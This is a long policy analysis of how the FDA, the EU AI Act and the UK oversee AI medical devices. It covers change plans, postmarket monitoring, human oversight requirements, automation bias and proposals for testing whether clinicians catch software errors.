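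The plan must also specify which version each update is compared with. If each update may be two percentage points less sensitive than the previous version, five updates could lower the software's sensitivity from 87% to 77% without violating the plan. Comparing each update with the version the FDA reviewed would prevent this. Congress guarded against a similar decline across competing devices. Under section 515C, a competitor can claim equivalence only to the version the FDA reviewed, not to one the maker later changed under a plan.

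### A gate moved earlier

A change plan mostly moves FDA approval earlier. The agency approves the test before the company has built the update, and the company then evaluates its own results. Inspectors can look at the records later, but the agency does not see them before the update reaches patients. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps manufacturers through FDA review, describes this in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) as "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved".

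The plan provides some continuing oversight, since its protocol can include monitoring after release and the FDA can require the company to report failures. But the process still starts mainly when the company wants to change something. If the clinics' patients change and the software gets worse, the plan allows the company to retrain it as agreed but does not require it to. This supports Babic, Gerke and colleagues' preference for monitoring over such plans.

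The plan gives makers less reason to avoid updates, though. This improves safety for a locked model with occasional updates, provided the acceptance tests are demanding.

### What the FDA can require after clearance

The FDA has considerable powers over devices already on sale, but it has to use most of them against the manufacturer, and many depend on a visible failure.

| The FDA can require | The FDA only recommends |
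|---|---|
| Makers report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | Makers follow the good machine learning practice principles |
| Makers handle complaints, investigate faulty products and correct the causes | Makers of ordinary 510(k) devices track drift at each hospital |
| Makers of certain higher-risk devices carry out surveillance studies that the FDA orders | Makers measure how well staff and software perform together after sale |
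| Makers of PMA devices complete studies set as conditions of approval | Makers follow the draft life-cycle guidance |
| Makers recall a device that could cause serious harm or death | |
| Hospitals report deaths and serious injuries linked to devices | |

The FDA can make some of the recommendations binding for a particular product, for instance through special controls or a condition of approval. Otherwise, a company that sells a cleared chest X-ray tool has no general duty to measure the tool's accuracy at every hospital each year.

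The FDA's fullest advice on the subject is its draft life-cycle guidance, published in January 2025. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a 67-page document on managing risks, data and the user interface throughout a product's life, with examples of the documents to submit. The recommendations cover deployment and maintenance as well as the application itself (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

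The guidance still appears to be a draft. The FDA's list for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 put the final version on the B-list, for documents the agency publishes if resources allow. In May 2026, *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) still explained the January 2025 text to device makers as a draft. Finalising it would settle the FDA's position but would not create binding duties, because FDA guidance is advisory.

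On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists the topics, including metrics, data sources, the interaction between people and AI, and the events that should trigger a reassessment. MedTech Dive reported that the agency received more than 100 comments. Commenters disagreed about whether vendors or hospitals should do the monitoring, and about what counts as harm. Andrea Downing, president of the patient group the Light Collective, wrote that patients experience a misfiring device as extra visits, extra tests and confusion about why their care has changed, which traditional reports rarely capture.

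The Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that existing quality rules were enough, citing those on feedback, complaints, faulty products and improvement, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, added that manufacturers already study device logs. Those rules work well when a device breaks but are weaker against drift, because a radiologist who sees slightly more false alarms each month may never complain. The American Hospital Association also noted that the FDA's reporting tool sorts problems only into malfunction, injury or death, with no category specific to AI. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) identifies another gap. After release, a design change triggers verification under the quality rules, but a model's performance can drift without a design change.

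### When a doctor's review replaces the gate

IDx-DR could operate without a human reader because it had passed a demanding FDA review. American law also allows a professional's ability to check software to take the place of FDA authorisation. Since 2016, some software that advises health professionals has been exempt from regulation as a device if the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so chest X-ray tools still need authorisation.

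In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on this decision-support software. It now intends not to enforce device requirements against some software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the central questions are still whether the software supports the professional's judgment or replaces it, and whether the professional can check its reasoning.

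The exemption relies heavily on doctors reviewing each decision. It depends on what the software enables the doctor to do and what its maker intends, so a product can qualify without anyone measuring whether doctors check its reasoning. If they stop checking after six months, the software has more influence than the exemption assumes, but no application or change has brought it to the FDA's attention. Automation bias is therefore a bigger threat with exempt software than with an authorised device, because the doctor may be the only safeguard.

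### The 2026 paper on generative AI

Both arrangements are harder to apply to generative AI. Reviewers cannot test every conversation with a chatbot, because it accepts almost any question and can answer the same one differently each time. Its maker may also have built it on another company's model, which that company can change. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions about such devices. On the accompanying page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency stresses that the paper is not guidance, changes no policy and does not address whether existing law would permit its ideas.

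The paper sorts functions by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The independence scale runs from providing information to recommending a particular action, then to acting under a clinician's supervision, and finally to full autonomy. By Innolitics' account, an AI that prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Advice on whether to go to the emergency department for chest pain also ranks high, even though the software only provides information, and adding "talk to your doctor" does not lower the rating. The FDA has thus made autonomy a main measure of risk, seven years after the American Medical Association complained that it was missing.

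For review before sale, the FDA borrows from the way medicine qualifies doctors. Makers would first test the finished device on benchmarks for skills such as recognising emergencies, staying within its role and admitting uncertainty. They would then confirm the results in conditions closer to practice. One method is shadow deployment, in which the device runs in a working clinic but its outputs do not affect care. This tests the software on real cases but cannot show how staff respond to its advice, which would take a study in which they use it.

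After a device is sold, its maker might repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review a sample of outputs and watch for drift. The FDA is considering "whether it is appropriate to accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more reliance on this monitoring, as quoted in Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026).

Four months earlier, the FDA had refused to exempt radiology software from clearance, partly because of the limitations of postmarket monitoring. The positions are compatible, since the radiology request would have removed the review, while under the new paper's proposal the review would remain but with weaker evidence. But the limitations of monitoring remain too. Lenz thinks the postmarket controls may need new legal powers, while the premarket controls appear to fit existing processes. If the FDA accepted weaker evidence before Congress granted those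 powers, it might not be able to compel the monitoring meant to compensate. Lenz also doubts that the agency will often accept postmarket monitoring in place of some premarket evidence. Earlier FDA guidance already allowed postmarket data to fill gaps in the evidence, and in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use that option.

Changes by an outside supplier are even harder to plan for, because a device maker can write a change plan for its own updates but may not know what the developer of the underlying model will alter. Arnold & Porter report that the FDA asked how makers should detect such changes and suggested a confidential file in which model developers could give the agency technical information. Filing would be voluntary, and the FDA recognised that developers have limited incentive to disclose, according to Innolitics.

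The FDA has little experience with generative AI devices. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI, none of them generative. Innolitics counts one, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. The counts may differ because UpDoc, as Innolitics describes it, is conversational on the outside but follows a fixed protocol inside. The FDA has begun a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies collect real-world data on digital health products while exempt from premarket authorisation requirements. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent. The pilot will give some indication of whether data from use can replace review before sale, although a small group of closely watched volunteers is an easier test than a whole market.

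### Who wants what from the FDA

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the generative AI paper, with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Businesses mostly worry about unpredictable requirements. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales as a guide to risk and evidence but not as a new classification system, which the Chamber fears would lead companies to design products around the boundaries between categories. The Chamber also asks the FDA not to presume that software for patients is riskier than software for professionals. The FDA is concerned that patients may be less able to judge an answer. The Chamber replies that how an answer leads to action matters more, since information to discuss at a later appointment differs from advice to change a dose today. This distinction is fair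 as long as the patient waits for the appointment before acting.

Innolitics wants the FDA to accept less premarket study in exchange for more monitoring after launch. It argues that a premarket study tests only one version of a device at one moment and costs a company money before it has any revenue, while monitoring continues after launch and catches failures that nobody predicted. The argument is strongest for rare errors and changes in the underlying model, and weakest for common errors that an ordinary trial would have found, because monitoring finds those only after patients have been exposed to them. Innolitics also sells the engineering and regulatory work that device makers would need.

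Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want responsibility to rest with developers, who they say are best placed to evaluate the tools. In *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine*, the American Medical Association calls for oversight based on risk. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA's paper would make monitoring mainly the manufacturer's job, with possible roles for others.

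Other critics think the paper's scope is too narrow. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, which represents young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. Monitoring plans for authorised devices would not cover products whose makers do not have to apply for authorisation.

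### The demand to regulate the whole system of use

The comments return to a criticism that Babic, Gerke and colleagues made before generative AI reached medicine. They described an "update problem", in which a regulator that has approved an algorithm must either hold the maker to the submitted version or let the algorithm adapt. A locked algorithm may not keep up with changes in the clinic, while an adaptive one can become unstable and give similar patients different answers. A change plan eases the choice between these risks, but it does not address the researchers' wider point that staff, payers and workflow also determine whether a device is safe.

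The FDA has partly taken this up. The IDx-DR trial tested the software with the inexperienced staff who would operate it, in the kind of office where it would be used. Under the 2021 principles, makers should assess the human-AI team, and the 2026 paper proposes evaluating the final device as users will encounter it, not just the underlying model. These measures can bring testing closer to ordinary use, but the testing still takes place before the device is marketed.

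The main reply to the critics is a legal one, that the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine. Some of the agency's digital health advisers questioned its involvement for that reason when they discussed generative AI in November 2024, RAPS reported. The advisers also disagreed about whether manufacturers or health systems should be responsible for a device's performance. Peter Elkin, who chairs biomedical informatics at the University at Buffalo, thought local governance probably mattered more than national governance because values are often local. The FDA can require a maker to provide training, but it has much less say over whether a hospital assigns enough staff to act on the alerts.

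According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to write a specific framework for models that academic medical centres build and use themselves. The framework would regulate these models, but not as commercial devices. This makes sense where one institution builds the model, employs its users and treats the patients, because it can see the whole system. Most hospitals, though, buy their AI from vendors. Owens told MedTech Dive that academic centres like hers do a lot of checking internally, and that vendors should keep their products working well, but in her experience "that's not always happening".

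## European Union: oversight designed before sale and exercised in use

The FDA can require a lot from a device's maker but has little control over how a hospital staffs the device. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts duties on both the maker and the hospital. Before sale, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it. Once the system is in use, the deployer (here, the hospital) must appoint people to do so. The Act provides for much closer checks on the design than on the deployer's oversight.

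Neither duty applies yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. For uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

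### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". The provider therefore has to decide before sale how this oversight will work. It can build measures into the product where this is technically feasible, such as a screen that prevents a report from being filed until a radiologist has opened the image. It can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second reading of certain films. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so the provider has to anticipate how staff will work in a hospital it may never have visited.

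The provider must also supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| The overseer must be able to | What this could mean for a radiologist using chest X-ray software |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing that it does badly on films from portable machines, and noticing if it suddenly flags twice as many patients |
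| Remain aware of automation bias | Learning how easy it is to skim a film that the software has left unmarked |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing that a score of 80 does not mean an 80% chance of cancer |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output | Reporting a nodule that the software missed |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Switching it off so that films go back to the ordinary reading queue |

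Article 14 requires the provider to enable a radiologist to remain aware of automation bias, but does not require the radiologist to resist that bias. If the radiologist takes a good training course and then accepts every output for a year, the provider has still supplied everything the article requires of it.

The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Police and border agencies are obvious users of this technology, so broad waivers would mean the rule covered far fewer uses.

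Much of the rule's value comes from requiring the two reviewers to check each match "separately". If each reviewer wrongly confirms a share m of false matches, and the correlation between their mistakes is r, both will confirm a share m² + r·m(1 − m). When each wrongly confirms 20%, 4% of false matches get past both if their mistakes are independent, and 12% do if the correlation is 0.5. If they always make the same mistakes, 20% get past, which is no better than one reviewer. Two officers who sit together and see the same confidence score are likely to make mistakes on the same faces.

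### Conformity assessment: the EU's gate

Before sale, the provider must put the system through a conformity assessment covering Article 14 and the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. No EU agency has the FDA's role. Some providers assess their own systems, and others use a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. The European Commission's *Article 43* and the Omnibus divide the assessments as follows.

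| Type of system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | The provider |
| Biometric systems | The provider, if it has fully applied recognised standards or specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in medical devices and certain other regulated products | Whoever assesses the product under its own safety law, which for diagnostic imaging software is usually a notified body |

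Nobody outside the company has to examine a hiring tool's oversight measures before the tool goes on sale. An imaging tool gets an independent review, in which the notified body can ask whether the measures suit the risks. But like an FDA review, this takes place before hospitals have used the product in routine care.

According to the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a provider can't avoid these requirements by promising that a person will check the outputs, because human involvement does not remove a system's high-risk status. If it did, a provider could escape Article 14 by pointing to the reviewer whom Article 14 is supposed to equip. American law takes nearly the opposite approach to some decision-support software, exempting it from device regulation because a professional can check its reasoning.

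A system on the list is also exempt from the high-risk category if it meets certain conditions and poses no significant risk of harm. The provider makes this judgment itself and must document it before sale, and the authorities can ask to see the document.

### What continues after sale

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Each condition addresses a plausible failure. For example, a junior doctor who spots an error may lack the authority to stop the system, and a senior doctor with that authority may have too many films to read. However, the article lets deployers decide how to organise their own resources, and it sets no staffing level, workload limit or performance test.

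A deployer must also follow the provider's instructions for use and monitor the system according to them. Where it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products after sale. The duty to suspend use is strong, but it begins only when somebody has noticed a problem.

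Article 26 legally requires hospitals to follow the provider's instructions for use. If those instructions tell hospitals to compare the software's results with final diagnoses every month, hospitals must do so. A notified body that cared about oversight in practice could press the provider to include such an instruction. The provider has a commercial reason to leave it out, because a product that requires monthly checks is harder to sell.

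Under Article 72, the provider has its own continuing duty to carry out post-market monitoring. It must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life and use them to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The Commission was going to lay down a template for the monitoring plan, but the Omnibus removed its power to do so and instead requires it to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The European Parliament and Council explain that this lets providers tailor monitoring to their organisations. The change also gives providers more room to monitor the software closely without monitoring the people who supervise it.

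After a serious incident, a deployer must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Providers must also report serious incidents under Article 73. As adopted in 2024, that article leaves injuries from AI medical devices to the reporting system in device law, and requires their providers to report under the AI Act only when an incident breaches fundamental rights obligations.

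A substantially modified system must undergo a new conformity assessment, even if only its current deployer will use the new version. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. A new intended purpose also counts as a substantial modification.

The Act makes an exception for changes planned in advance. If a system continues to learn after sale, its provider can determine the permitted changes at the initial assessment and describe them in the technical documentation. Those changes then do not count as substantial modifications. The provider of an X-ray tool might specify that the software will adjust its alert threshold to each hospital's patients, within stated limits. This resembles an American change plan, which lets reviewers examine a change before it is made.

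All these rules are about changes to the AI system. A hospital that halves the time its radiologists have for each film may weaken oversight more than any software update would, but nobody has to reassess anything because the software is the same. Drift also leaves the software unchanged, so it doesn't require reassessment either.

A hospital that alters the software can take on much heavier duties. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, explains that whoever makes a substantial modification may become the new provider of the modified system. A hospital that retrained an X-ray tool on its own films could therefore become responsible for conformity assessment and post-market monitoring.

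Under the Omnibus, the original company then stops being the provider of that version. It must still provide technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. CERRE wants the extent of these obligations clarified because they may cover suppliers that do not work in high-risk areas. A hospital that builds a diagnostic tool on a general-purpose model could be left unaware of the model's weak points if the supplier has ruled out high-risk conversion.

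### An X-ray tool's path through the rules

Suppose that in 2029 a company launches software that marks possible lung nodules on chest X-rays. A notified body confirms that radiologists can dismiss a mark or add their own, that the instructions warn about poor-quality films, and that the training material covers automation bias. A hospital buys the software, trains three radiologists and authorizes them to switch it off.

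Eight months later the hospital buys new portable X-ray machines, and the software begins to miss small nodules on their films. The software has not changed, so there is no substantial modification. But the hospital controls the input, so Article 26 requires it to make sure that the new films are suitable. If nobody in the radiology department realizes that this duty applies to the new machines, only the radiologists can catch the missed nodules. By then they have seen thousands of correct results and spend less time on films the software leaves unmarked.

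| What needs checking | Who checks | When |
|---|---|---|
| The company's oversight measures and instructions | The notified body | Before sale, and after a substantial modification |
| The software's performance across hospitals | The company | Throughout the product's life |
| The hospital's choice, training and support of overseers | The hospital; an authority, if it investigates | No fixed time |
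| The software's output on each film | A radiologist | Before the report goes out |
| Whether radiologists still catch the software's errors | Nobody, unless the instructions or the hospital's own policy call for it | No required time |

One patient's tumour is found 14 months after a nodule was missed. The hospital and the company can investigate, but they may no longer be able to reconstruct what happened. Article 26 requires hospitals to keep the system's automatic logs for a period appropriate to its purpose, and for at least six months. A hospital that kept them for only six months would have deleted the record of what the software displayed when the nodule was missed. Six months is too short for a cancer tool, and an inspector could object on the basis of the article's reference to purpose.

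Through its monitoring, the company might notice the problem sooner if several hospitals had bought the same machines and sent it their final diagnoses. It would then learn that the software was missing nodules. To learn whether the radiologists were missing them too, it would need the hospitals' final reports and some way of telling which were wrong.

The company could adjust the software for new machines without a new assessment if the software keeps learning and the company had described the adjustment at the initial assessment. If the company wants the software to detect pneumonia as well, the software's purpose changes and the notified body has to assess it again. Even then, the notified body would examine the company's product and files, and would have no particular reason to visit the hospital's reading room.

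### The missing measure of effectiveness

Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively" but gives no measure of effectiveness. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, argue that this makes compliance very hard to test, because it is unclear when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough, or how an inspector could tell that someone recognises their own automation bias. Citing Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues, they warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant. After an accident, a company could defend whatever it did as the best option available. Small businesses without a compliance department may instead respond to the uncertainty by not using AI at all.

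Langer and colleagues describe two ways to test human oversight. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that there is a stop button and that overseers have been trained and told about automation bias. This takes few resources, but the auditor can end up certifying oversight that doesn't work. Alternatively, researchers could run an experiment in which they record how many wrong outputs overseers detect and correct in a set time. Such experiments need people who know how to run them, and results from one workplace may not hold in another. It is also unsettled how often to repeat either test, for instance after each software update or whenever staff change.

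An invented example shows how little a checklist can reveal. Two hospitals each run the software on 10,000 films, and it is wrong on 500 of them. Their radiologists have the same training and the same override button. At both hospitals, the radiologists wrongly change 2% of the software's correct results. The hospitals differ only in how many of the software's errors their radiologists catch.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
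|---|---|---|
| Software errors that radiologists correct | 300 (60%) | 150 (30%) |
| Software errors that remain | 200 | 350 |
| Correct results that radiologists wrongly change | 190 | 190 |
| Wrong final reports | 390 | 540 |

Both hospitals would pass the checklist, but Hospital B ends up with more wrong reports after human review than the 500 the software would have produced alone. In general, review reduces errors only if c/w is greater than (1 − e)/e, where c is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, w is the share of correct outputs that they make wrong, and e is the software's error rate. With an error rate of 5%, the threshold is 19, so radiologists who make 2% of correct results wrong must correct more than 38% of errors for review to help. If the software's error rate falls to 1%, the threshold rises to 99, and radiologists who still make 2% of correct results wrong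 would add more errors than they removed, even if they corrected every software error.

The calculation weights all errors equally, but hospitals should not, because a missed tumour usually matters more than an unnecessary scan. The main reply to the critics also relies on this difference between errors. Article 14 covers hiring and credit as well as medicine, and the harm from different errors varies too much for one number to fit them all. Langer and colleagues accept that oversight depends on context, since some overseers need sustained vigilance and others need training in ethical reasoning. EU product legislation also commonly sets a goal and leaves the tests to technical standards, which experts can revise more easily than a statute.

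The reply explains why Article 14 contains no pass mark, but not why the Act never expressly requires a deployer to measure whether its overseers catch errors. The EU could have required every hospital to record its own c and w and left the acceptable level to each field.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by adding an experiment when a checklist result is unclear. But Hospital B's checklist result would be clear, so it would not prompt an experiment. A short experiment at every site, with longer studies for the riskiest systems, would be more likely to find the problem.

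### What the standards and guidance would test

Much now depends on the series of standards on trustworthy AI that CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's standards organisations, are drafting. They first planned to treat logging, transparency and human oversight together, but in the May 2026 draft of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), part 1 covers only logging, and oversight now has its own document, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards institute, published that draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

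The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that the draft has clauses on both awareness of automation bias and testing for it. That goes further than Article 14, which mentions only awareness. Other clauses cover overload, how quickly an overseer must react, and what to do when real-time intervention is technically infeasible. The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also has a clause on keeping reviewers independent in biometric identification, which would help with the correlated mistakes described above.

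It is less clear from the draft's structure whether the bias test happens only once. A clause on reviewing oversight assignments comes under risk management, which the Act treats as a continuous process, and this suggests some repetition. But *AI trustworthiness framework. Part 3*, from the British standards body BSI, describes the document as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A provider could test for automation bias on a group of volunteer radiologists before launch, but a hospital would still not know how prone its own staff are to that bias on a busy night.

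An international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, is also in preparation. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists it as a draft whose German comment period ended on 16 February 2026. As guidance, the standard can recommend that providers test oversight but is not designed to set a pass mark. It also would not give providers the legal benefit of a harmonised European standard. Providers that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act once the EU has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal.

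Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), offers the most concrete test in a non-binding guide to Article 14, written as part of a pilot in which companies tried out the Act's requirements. The guide suggests that providers build in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs. In its example, an AI insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor must notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right dose. The hospital would run such tests before launch and use them in training, but never on the live system, where a planted error could harm a patient.

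Planted errors show how often doctors catch mistakes, which a checklist cannot, but a small test gives only a rough estimate. If a doctor catches 18 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 70% to 97%. Doctors also expect errors during a test, while in ordinary work they may not have seen one for weeks. The tests are most useful if the hospital repeats them and watches the trend. AESIA doesn't say how often to repeat them, but it advises paying special attention to training and evaluation when a new version arrives.

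The guide also recommends that the system record both its proposal and the person's final action. A hospital could use these records to calculate how often its doctors overrule the software. A falling rate might mean that the software has improved or that the doctors have stopped checking its proposals. Planting errors would help the hospital tell which.

AESIA usually recommends reviewing each decision made by a high-risk system. It is reluctant to endorse intervening afterward because some harms are hard to reverse, but it concedes that there are often too many decisions to review each one. The European draft's separate category for retrospective review looks more realistic for heavily used systems, provided a later reviewer can still correct the errors.

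| Document | What a provider would test | Once or repeatedly | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-3 | Automation bias | Clause headings include a review of assignments but no testing interval | Draft; German comment period closed in October 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | No compulsory test, because it is guidance | No compulsory interval | Draft; German comment period closed in February 2026 |
| AESIA's guide | Supplies a mode that lets deployers test their staff with planted errors | Before launch and in training, with no set interval | Non-binding; dated 10 December 2025, with an update due after the Omnibus |

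The Omnibus requires the Commission to issue guidelines on provisions including Articles 14 and 26. The Commission could use them to explain to hospitals what competent and well-supported oversight looks like.

### What the Omnibus changes for medical devices

The European Parliament and Council say they set the new dates because standards and national authorities were late. The delay gives standards bodies time to finish, but it also gives companies longer to put high-risk systems on the market before the rules for them start. Those systems stay exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, and the exemption covers later units of the same type and model. A hospital could therefore buy an X-ray tool in 2030 that doesn't have to meet Article 14's oversight requirements, because the company sold the first copy in July 2028.

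The exemption covers operators, a term that includes deployers, so the hospital would have no Article 26 duties for that tool either. The exemption also gives companies a reason to avoid significant improvements, much as the cost of a new FDA review once did in the United States. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whatever their age, and this may include some products for public hospitals.

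Other amendments have mixed effects. The Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Now they only have to take measures to support AI literacy, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still sets a stricter requirement for high-risk systems, whose overseers must be competent and trained. More helpfully, the Omnibus extends to AI in medical devices a scheme for testing systems in real-world conditions before sale. A company could use it to observe how radiologists respond to wrong outputs during a working day, which no laboratory test can fully reproduce.

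Medical devices remain under the Act, but the Commission may limit particular requirements where device law already gives equivalent or better protection. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. It may limit Article 14 in this way, but not Articles 26 or 72. Device law requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use errors, which overlaps with Article 14. But a radiologist who trusts a wrong result may be using the software exactly as intended, so the two protections are hard to call equivalent.

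Parliament had wanted to go further and put the AI requirements for products into each product's own law. MedTech Europe, the device makers' trade body, reports that the Council, which represents the member states, preferred parallel requirements under the AI Act and the product law, and prevailed. The industry now hopes to achieve what Parliament wanted through the Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the EU's two medical device regulations. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the proposal would make device rules the primary framework for AI medical devices.

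A specialist at the testing company TÜV SÜD told RAPS that the AI Act's requirements would in effect move into Annex I of the device regulations, which lists what a device must achieve to be safe. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* says the Commission would update that annex to take account of the AI Act.

The move could affect hospitals more than manufacturers. The Omnibus has already made a similar change for machinery, and it lists the parts of the Act that machinery law must reflect. The list includes Article 14's requirements, post-market monitoring and incident reporting, but omits Article 26. If the device revision followed that model, manufacturers would still have to design for oversight, but hospitals could lose the express duty to appoint competent people with authority to carry it out. Legislators could prevent this by writing an equivalent duty into device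 law, although a rule about hospital staff would fit awkwardly in a list of requirements for devices.

The revision is still under negotiation. Parliament's public health committee has proposed changes that largely keep the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The member states announced their position on 8 December 2026. They want streamlined rules for devices with AI and an end to routine five-year recertification for most products, according to The Brussels Times' *EU takes major step on medical device rules, shifting recertification focus* (2026). Higher-risk devices such as artificial heart valves would face one reassessment after five years.

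TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing organisations, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that fewer independent checks would leave gaps in safety. Its members earn money from these checks, so it is not neutral, and five years is a long time to wait between recertifications of software. But recertification is one of the few fixed occasions when an outsider must re-examine a device even if no accident or update has prompted it.

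## United Kingdom: supervised use before full authorisation

While EU member states want to end routine recertification for most medical devices, the British government has accepted a plan to combine closer monitoring of AI devices after sale with earlier access to products that are not yet proven.

The plan comes from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, set it up in September 2025 as an independent advisory group. Two NHS doctors led it: Alastair Denniston, a hospital eye specialist and professor of regulatory science, and Henrietta Hughes, a GP and England's Patient Safety Commissioner. The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, and the government accepted all of them on 6 October (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's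 Recommendations*, 2026). Many still need guidance, new regulations or money before they change hospital practice.

### Rules written for finished products

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 apply to AI that its maker intends for a medical purpose, while Northern Ireland follows EU device law. An approved body, the British equivalent of a notified body, generally assesses products above Class I, the lowest risk class, before sale. Makers of ordinary Class I devices declare for themselves that their products meet the requirements and register them with the MHRA.

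Many AI products take this easier route of self-declaration, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The Commission found that self-declaration leaves limited understanding of the risks and benefits to patients, and that some of these products may need more than registration before use. It wants a classification system that reflects clinical risk and the device's whole life, and a clearer definition of when software counts as a medical device.

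Device law does not cover products outside that definition. Ambient voice technology, for example, listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. The MHRA's recent guidance leaves such products unregulated if they only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. The clinician's review replaces the regulator's, as it does under the American exemption for decision-support software, and a clinician who skims the draft could file notes containing a wrong dose.

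The Commission's other main criticism is that regulators designed current approaches for products that were "more static and easier to reliably assess at a single point in time". AI products may change quickly, and their performance depends on the data, staff and workflows around them. Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, told a parliamentary inquiry in June 2026 that the agency's methods also assume a long development time, which suits medicines better than AI.

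British law already requires some monitoring. Since 16 June 2025, companies selling devices in Great Britain have had to run a post-market surveillance system, collect safety and performance data under a written plan, and look for trends. They must report a serious incident to the MHRA within 15 days, or sooner after a death or when there is a serious threat to public health. These rules cover every kind of device, from hip implants to software. Each company writes its own plan, so how closely anyone tracks a diagnostic tool's accuracy depends largely on the company and on the results hospitals share with it.

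### Too loose or too strict

Between December 2025 and February 2026, the Commission invited anyone interested to comment on the rules and received 761 responses. HTN reports that 73% of respondents thought the current framework insufficient to ensure safety and performance standards. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) shows that dissatisfaction on safety and performance ranged from 58% in the least critical group to 81% among patients and the public.

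The groups disagreed about whether the rules are too loose or too restrictive. Among patients and the public, 77% called them somewhat or too loose, while 65% of industry respondents called them somewhat or too restrictive. Health professionals leaned towards too loose, by 52% to 37%. Healthcare providers, the organisations that buy AI, leaned towards too restrictive, by 48% to 38%.

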